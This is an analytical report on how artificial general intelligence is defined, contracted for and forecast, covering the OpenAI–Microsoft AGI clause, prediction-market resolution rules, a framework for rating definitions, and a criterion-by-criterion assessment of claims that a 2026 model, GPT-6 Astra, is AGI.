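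Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). According to a report summarised by OODA Loop, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, believed that the company could nearly declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Both men may be sincere, but they are poor judges because each one's opinion matched his company's interest. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a legal dispute as almost inevitable, given the secrecy of the agreement and the sums involved.

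The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The companies changed the terms again in April 2026, and the new terms, as announced by OpenAI (2026), do not mention AGI.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
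| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None; the licence is non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Sharing of revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft no longer pays |

The October agreement had already made a declaration of AGI much less dangerous for Microsoft, which would have kept its access to OpenAI's models afterwards. Microsoft would still have lost its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods. With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone, but the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. OpenAI did not announce who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply.

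In February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, they made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so under the published terms no payment now depends on AGI. Willison takes the new wording to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the public documents don't explain the change or show whether the panel still has any function.

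The change made it much less risky for OpenAI's executives to use the term AGI. In September 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A year earlier, his statement would have raised the question with Microsoft of whether OpenAI was declaring AGI.

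### Settling the matter by written rules

People who bet on AGI face the same problem as the two companies, and they usually deal with it by writing down beforehand what will count as AGI. Marcus and Brundage did this with their ten tasks. Forecasting sites do it with resolution criteria, the rules for deciding how a question turned out.

One of the best-known examples is on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast future events. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which someone would announce a single, unified system that could do four things:

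- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from pictures of the pages
- learn to play a classic Atari video game.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tasks as done. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. But these are three different models, and the question requires one system to do all four tasks. The SAT condition also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the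 internet has probably seen more than that, and outsiders can't check. Mollick's count therefore doesn't satisfy the rules, though it is reasonable evidence that the tasks are within reach of AI.

In late October 2025, the forecasters' estimate for this question was 17 October 2027. By mid-2026, Metaculus listed it as 3 September 2027, only about six weeks earlier. Over the same period, the estimate for a harder question about "general" AI moved from June 2033 to November 2030. The easier question's date may have changed little because it now depends less on what AI can do than on whether anyone runs all four tests on one system under the stated conditions.

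Fixed rules prevent an announcement from settling the matter. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in November 2026, two months after Brockman's statement, with an estimate of April 2030. However, a system might meet such rules without being what people meant by AGI. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is too weak at 76%. That market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets Metaculus' rules AGI, so it relies on the personal judgement that written rules were supposed to replace.

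Other markets avoid defining AGI by depending only on whether someone claims it. A Polymarket rule, reproduced by Struct, relies mainly on official information from OpenAI. A market on the exchange Kalshi requires an official company announcement of AGI in "specific, explicit phrasing" before April 2028, according to Octagon AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a national government would declare that AGI had been achieved in its country. The declaration had to come from an official source and use the term AGI.

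These rules are easy to apply, although Brockman's personal belief shows that even an announcement can be ambiguous. The markets' prices are easy to misread. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed a 44% chance of "yes" before 2030, but "yes" requires an announcement, and the rule names OpenAI as the source that verifies it. The figure therefore estimates the chance that OpenAI will announce AGI by then. OpenAI could make the market resolve "yes" with a press release, or keep it at "no" by avoiding the term, whatever its systems could do.

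### Judging the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones proposed a way to compare definitions in June 2026. The Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI, or DAF-AGI, does not decide whether a system is AGI. It rates how well a definition would work as a public standard, using five criteria:

1. **Operationalizability.** Competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome.
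2. **Generality.** The definition requires breadth across domains fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for.
3. **Autonomy.** It specifies whether a system must set its own goals.
4. **Reference standard.** It specifies whom or what to compare the system with.
5. **Procedural stability.** The same rule means the same thing over time, with a record of changes, and no revision applies to results that are already known.

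Each criterion gets a rating of high, partial or low, with written reasons. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine the ratings into a total, because that would hide the disagreements they are meant to show.

| Definition | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Reference | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than humans at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
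| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's definition, tested with ARC | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The first row combines common claims and is not a published definition. Its low ratings are convincing, because a claimant can choose the tasks and the humans used for comparison after seeing the results. Some of the high ratings are too generous. The ten-domain definition gets "high" for both its reference standard and its testing, although a typical graduate could not get full marks and examiners may choose their own tests.

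The second part of the framework audits the institutions behind a definition. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. The audit describes these arrangements but does not rate them. A definition can do well on the five criteria and still leave all these powers with one company.

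The Microsoft clause shows what the audit adds. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had the power to certify AGI and an interest in the result. The 2025 agreement gave part of the certification to outsiders, and the 2026 agreement removed the known financial consequences. The companies could renegotiate because both had signed the contract. Aguilera Briones worries about countries that adopt a laboratory's definition in their own laws or strategies and have no say when the laboratory changes it. The nineteen countries in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index produce about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.12% of AI investment, so they mostly use standards written elsewhere. Such a country needs experts who can test an imported definition and officials who can reject a revision, but it doesn't need to write its own definition.

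DAF-AGI is largely untested. Its author, Aguilera Briones, chose the definitions, rated them and judged the results, and nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and discloses that wider use of the framework would help their own research programme. The audit questions are still worth asking because they are mostly factual and don't depend on the ratings.

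### Whether to keep the term

Hanna and Bender would abandon the term "AGI". They argue that talk of AGI makes a program that predicts words seem able to repair social services or do science by itself, and that it encourages people to neglect present problems for the sake of a promised abundance. They connect this talk to policy, including the Stargate data centre project and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They also cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concern about AI's climate emissions, arguing that AGI will solve climate change.

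Schmidt's argument is a good example of the abuse they describe, because it excuses present harm by appealing to a future machine. But promoters can misuse a term even when it has a testable meaning, as advertisers do with "clinically proven". Some of their other examples concern claims about "AI" in general, so dropping the term "AGI" would not have prevented those claims. Their description of chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words, fits poorly with later systems that can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people.

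Other researchers want the field to drop AGI as a research goal. The strongest version of their case, as Aguilera Briones presents it, is that "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description. People who disagree about AGI are often disagreeing about which abilities are worth building, and no experiment can settle that. Treating AGI as a single goal hides this disagreement, because the name sounds as if people agree on what it means. On this view, researchers should name the specific system they want, such as one that can diagnose rare diseases, and explain why it is worth building.

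The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that a destination can be clear from a distance even if its boundary is vague up close. Someone driving from Scotland to London knows which way to go, although nobody can point to the exact spot where London begins. Similarly, people in 2015 could sensibly aim for machines with human-like breadth, or worry about them, without knowing how to classify a system that writes excellent software but keeps no memory of its user from one day to the next.

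Irving's reply is a good defence of the term as a direction for research. It also explains why the term became harder to use as systems improved, since borderline cases matter only when systems are close to qualifying. It doesn't justify using the term in contracts or laws, where people must be able to tell whether a given system qualifies. For those purposes the critics' advice to be specific is better, and much safety work already follows it. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its users or could help with a cyberattack, and set limits accordingly, without deciding whether it is AGI.

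### When it is fair to move the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by replacing each test as soon as a system passes it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes this charge against Gary Marcus. It notes that Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition but answered the claims about Astra with the ten tasks from his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

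The timing doesn't support the charge. Marcus and Brundage agreed on the ten tasks at the end of 2024, almost a year before the ten-domain definition appeared. There is also no sign that Marcus was abandoning a test that Astra had passed, because in the month before Astra's launch the definition's website listed no model later than GPT-5. Forrester is right, however, that some of the tasks are beyond nearly every human. Someone who supports two standards that differ so much in difficulty should say which one a system has to meet to count as AGI.

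A system's success is sometimes a good reason to change the test. Many people thought that playing chess well required general intelligence until Deep Blue, which could do nothing else, beat the world champion. It would have been silly to call Deep Blue generally intelligent just to be consistent with the old test. Critics could fairly change the test because they could name something specific that Deep Blue lacked, and anyone could check it.

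ARC Prize had a different good reason for replacing its second format, since training on ARC material had made the scores less trustworthy. It published its reason, kept the old scores and applied the new format only to later tests. Aguilera Briones regards an earlier change, from the first version to the second, as a model of how to revise a standard, but still rates the definition's stability as partial because scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

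A revised test for AGI is suspect if the only thing wrong with the old one is that a machine passed it. One check is whether critics would have made the same objection to the old test if the machine had failed. Another is whether most adults could pass the new test. If they couldn't, it may still be a fair test of something more ambitious than human-level generality.

People who claim that a system is AGI also change the criteria, usually to make them easier to meet. For example, someone who cites exam results as proof that a system meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter has substituted an easier criterion. Choosing among many tests can also make a system look either less or more capable than it is. Suppose the tests are independent. A system that passes 95% of fair tests still has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20, so a critic who can keep adding tests will probably find a failure.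 A system that passes only 10% has an 88% chance of passing at least one of 20, so a promoter who can pick the test will probably find a success.

The best protection is to let the verdict under the original criteria stand. If a single system meets all four conditions of the Metaculus question, the question should resolve "yes", even if every forecaster has come to think the conditions too easy. They could then write a harder question for future systems. Whoever writes it should disclose any stake in the answer, whether that is a company's shares or a critic's bet.

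## Judging one claim: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Their claims differed, and neither man explained how to check his.

### What Brockman, Huang and OpenAI claimed

According to Information Age, an Australian technology news site, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and he thought "it might be about this model". Axios reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

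He was vaguer about which model would qualify in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, before the launch, when he thought that OpenAI's previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast of how people will use the term, and it could come true even if Astra fell short. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes a firmer remark, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but that is still a personal belief.

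Computer control seems to have impressed Brockman most. He told Stratechery that it had crossed a threshold for him, and called it almost a "universal connector" to other software. This is a reasonable argument for breadth but a weaker one for competence, since Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is only a partial score.

Huang made a much simpler claim on X on 6 September, giving the credit to Astra: "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang's post cited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips for training Astra and another 400,000 on the way, but the amount of computing power OpenAI bought is not evidence of what the model can do. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion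 in OpenAI in February, so Huang had a financial stake in whether Astra counted as AGI.

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier announcements by Huang that AGI had arrived. In March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. If AGI had already arrived by then, it could arrive again with Astra only if he had changed the definition, and his September post didn't give one. There is also no evidence that Astra meets the March definition. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the idea remains "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a company.

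OpenAI claimed less than either man. Its launch announcement called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and relied on benchmark results. The Next Web reported that the company's official account did not use the term AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also suggested it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

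The AGI Society found no definition, test or threshold in either Brockman's or Huang's statement. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, the claim is incomplete. In his published remarks, Brockman doesn't specify which humans the phrase refers to, what the system must be smarter at, or which tools and memory it may use. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised these questions with Information Age.

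### The replies from researchers

ARC Prize had the strongest evidence in Astra's favour but declined to call it AGI. In its best-documented run on ARC-AGI-3, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. This surprised ARC Prize's staff, who had expected before the benchmark's launch that a machine able to solve its games would still need more moves than a person. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone, but it had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, its co-founder, wrote that the evidence was not there yet.

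In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers are easy to verify, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this prediction. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 50.0% on the company's internal design tasks and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. The gap is only weak support for his prediction because the tests differ in difficulty.

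According to Forrester, Marcus objected that Huang's post contained "no evidence and no definitions". He was right, but that doesn't show that the post's claim is false.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right. A few such failures would refute the claim that Astra is AGI if AGI means matching every human mental ability, as Walsh understood it, but not if it means matching people at most tasks. Johnson doubted the claim on the grounds that no definition or measurement of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. That is a reason to withhold judgement, because if nobody can measure AGI, nobody can show that Astra has it or lacks it.

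Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra and told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is a weak objection to a claim of *human-level* ability, because most people can't do what Goertzel can. A list of ordinary things that he can do and Astra can't would be a stronger objection. Joscha Bach complained that today's systems use vast amounts of computing power for even the simplest query. That matters under definitions based on efficiency, but not under those based on finished work.

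The economist Basil Halperin, of the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He looks for signs of it in real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about a point. If investors believed that AGI would soon bring growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%, but they were far below that after Astra's release. This is good evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, but it is only indirect evidence about Astra, because investors can be wrong and a very capable system might still take years to change the economy.

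### Those who already accepted AGI

Some researchers think artificial general intelligence arrived before the announcement. Chen and colleagues, four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already had human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are already artificial systems with general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates it even earlier, to the first large language models.

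Astra almost certainly meets these researchers' standards for AGI, but so do earlier models. The researchers would therefore agree with Huang that AGI exists, but not that it arrived in September. Their definitions give no reason to treat the release as a turning point, however much better Astra is than its predecessors.

The research firm Forrester came closest to supporting Huang. It declared that AGI had arrived but was "barely competent", using criteria it had published in August 2025. These required software that can learn new skills, collaborate, and build its own tools. Astra met the tool-building requirement by writing new programs to play unfamiliar games. It only just met the learning requirement, and Forrester notes that its learning "dies with the run". It was weakest at collaboration, because current models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months as a colleague does.

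Forrester deserves credit for fixing its criteria a year in advance. But the first of its four stages requires only that a system work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many people would call narrow. The verdict is consistent with Forrester's own definition but gives little support to anyone who uses AGI to mean human-level breadth.

### The AGI Society's comparison

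On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests. The list includes Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Atari games, household robots, self-driving cars and automated scientific discovery. It also includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to produce something its designers can't explain by how they built it.

The AGI Society concluded that Astra's results are evidence on several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, its table lists evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results for Astra.

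This inventory is useful, and a fairer response to Huang than another argument over the word. But it can't support a single verdict, because the tests were designed for different purposes and have no common pass mark. A person who can't drive or play Atari is still generally intelligent. Reaching a verdict requires taking one definition at a time and comparing its requirements with what Astra has done.

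### A verdict for each criterion

The table below applies five kinds of AGI definition to Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026, including the company's memory features wherever a definition allows them. "Undetermined" means the available results don't settle whether Astra meets the definition.

| Criterion | Evidence on Astra | What the evidence leaves out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning:** acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with preserved reasoning, 62.7% with the standard harness | Skills that take weeks to learn, unpredictable settings, physical skills | Undetermined |
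| **Ability list:** full marks in all ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4; very good retrieval from long inputs | A score in each domain; lasting memory without external tools | Not met |
| **Graded level:** match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks ("Competent AGI") | High scores in mathematics, science and programming | Comparisons with skilled adults over a broad sample of mental tasks | Undetermined |
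| **Work:** outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; 65% of the marks on Epoch AI's own jobs | Whole jobs lasting months; physical work | Not met |
| **Single tests:** the imitation game, the coffee test, or eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Learning new games and formalising a major proof, which bear on two of the ten tasks | Astra's own result in the imitation game; making coffee in a strange kitchen; most of the ten tasks | Undetermined |

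The first verdict is the closest to "met". Astra showed that it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from less experience than most people need. But ARC Prize's definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, and the games don't test skills that take months of practice. If "any skill" includes physical skills such as wiring a house, meeting the definition also requires evidence that no computer game can provide.

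The second verdict depends on long-term memory. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier parts of the work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding the right items in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. Both abilities help with a long project, but neither shows that the model itself retains anything after the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tests don't allow such aids. Astra's weights are fixed, like GPT-5's, so it should get the same zero out of ten for memory storage. Its total would then be at most 90%, and the definition requires 100%.

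That conclusion is based on how the model works, not on published memory test results. Anyone who thinks saved notes should count could change the verdict to "undetermined", but not yet to "met", because that would also require Astra's scores for hearing, vision and the other domains.

Astra's mathematical ability can't make up the difference, because GPT-5 had already earned full marks for mathematics under the ten-domain definition in 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, up from 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost nobody could match that score. The improvement is very valuable to mathematicians, but it doesn't raise the AGI score.

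On DeepMind's graded scale, Astra is at least "Emerging AGI", since ChatGPT reached that level in 2023. It may well be "Competent" too, but showing this would require testing it on a broad range of tasks and comparing it on each one with people who have the relevant skill. High scores in a few technical subjects aren't enough. The launch results also make it hard to place Astra on a different level from its competitors. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, OpenAI lists it at 61.2, below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall performance should probably call those two models AGI as well.

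The case against Astra is clearer on work. OpenAI's Charter doesn't exclude physical jobs, and the launch announcement gives no results for physical tasks. Evaluators connected Astra to a robot arm that month, but this is far from showing that it could do the work of a nurse or a plumber. The evidence on office work is stronger but still insufficient. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, more than twice Sol's 18.1%. On Epoch AI's own jobs, it didn't meet the standard the organisation expects of its staff. Astra might meet a definition that covered only short, well-specified digital tasks, but "most economically valuable work" includes much more.

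Marcus wrote on launch day that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He was asking for Astra to try them, so his statement should not be counted as a score of zero out of ten. The ARC games resemble the task of learning a new video game, although they are far simpler than most commercial games. Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task of converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if both count as successes, Astra would need six more.

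### Credit for another model's mathematics

OpenAI's stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. The proof is the evidence most likely to lead to the wrong verdict, because a news reader could easily take it for Astra's work.

Whether a judge credits the Navier–Stokes proof to Astra or to the model that found it could decide the Marcus–Brundage bet. If Astra could do the seven tasks that don't require prize-winning work, it would be one short of the pass mark. It would pass if the judge credited it with the proof and counted the proof as a discovery of Nobel calibre. If the judge credited the other model, Astra would fail, and that model would still have to show that it could do other tasks on the list, such as following a film and writing an obituary.

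A judge should count Astra's own mathematical results. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped to reduce it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood unchanged for more than 80 years. These results are better evidence about Goertzel's "creative spark" than users' impressions of the model, though it is unclear how much of the first result came from people.

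The same care should apply to a claim that OpenAI, as a company, has achieved AGI. Huang's claim was about Astra, whereas this one would be about all of OpenAI's systems, which together can do more than Astra can. They are a sensible subject for a claim, and may be what Brockman meant by "we're there".

### Evidence from older and newer versions

The shared name "Astra" can cause a similar mistake, which is crediting the September model with a later model's results. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, but that doesn't make the September model any better. If a later version passed the 48-hour memory tests, OpenAI would have met that requirement only then, and Huang's claim would still have lacked the evidence when he made it.

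A newer model's failures are slightly better evidence about an older model than its successes are. If a newer and generally stronger model can't do a job, the older one probably couldn't either. This isn't certain, because an update can make a model worse at some tasks while improving it overall.

Critics can also make the mistake of holding another model's shortcomings against Astra. Roytburg's article about Astra includes Halperin's account of asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. An AGI should be able to handle everyday tasks like this, so Astra should be tested on the same task, but Halperin's experience is no reason to assume that it would fail.

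GPT-4.5's success in the imitation game doesn't show how Astra would do either, so Astra has to be tested separately. A later model might converse well enough to repeat that success and still do worse, for example if its training made it less willing to pose as human.

### Whether later models change the verdicts

Results from October and November 2026 strengthen some of the evidence but do not change any of the five verdicts. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores are stronger evidence that AI can learn such games, but the games are of the same kind as before, so the scores add no evidence about skills that take months to acquire.

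GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees, so the verdict on work is still "not met" for these newer systems. On the ability list, higher scores in mathematics or programming can't make up for the missing ten points for memory storage. The graded level still depends on a broad comparison with skilled adults, which a higher score on an existing benchmark can't replace.

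The later results weaken the case that AGI arrived on 3 September. If mastering the ARC games were enough, at least three companies would have had AGI by the end of November.
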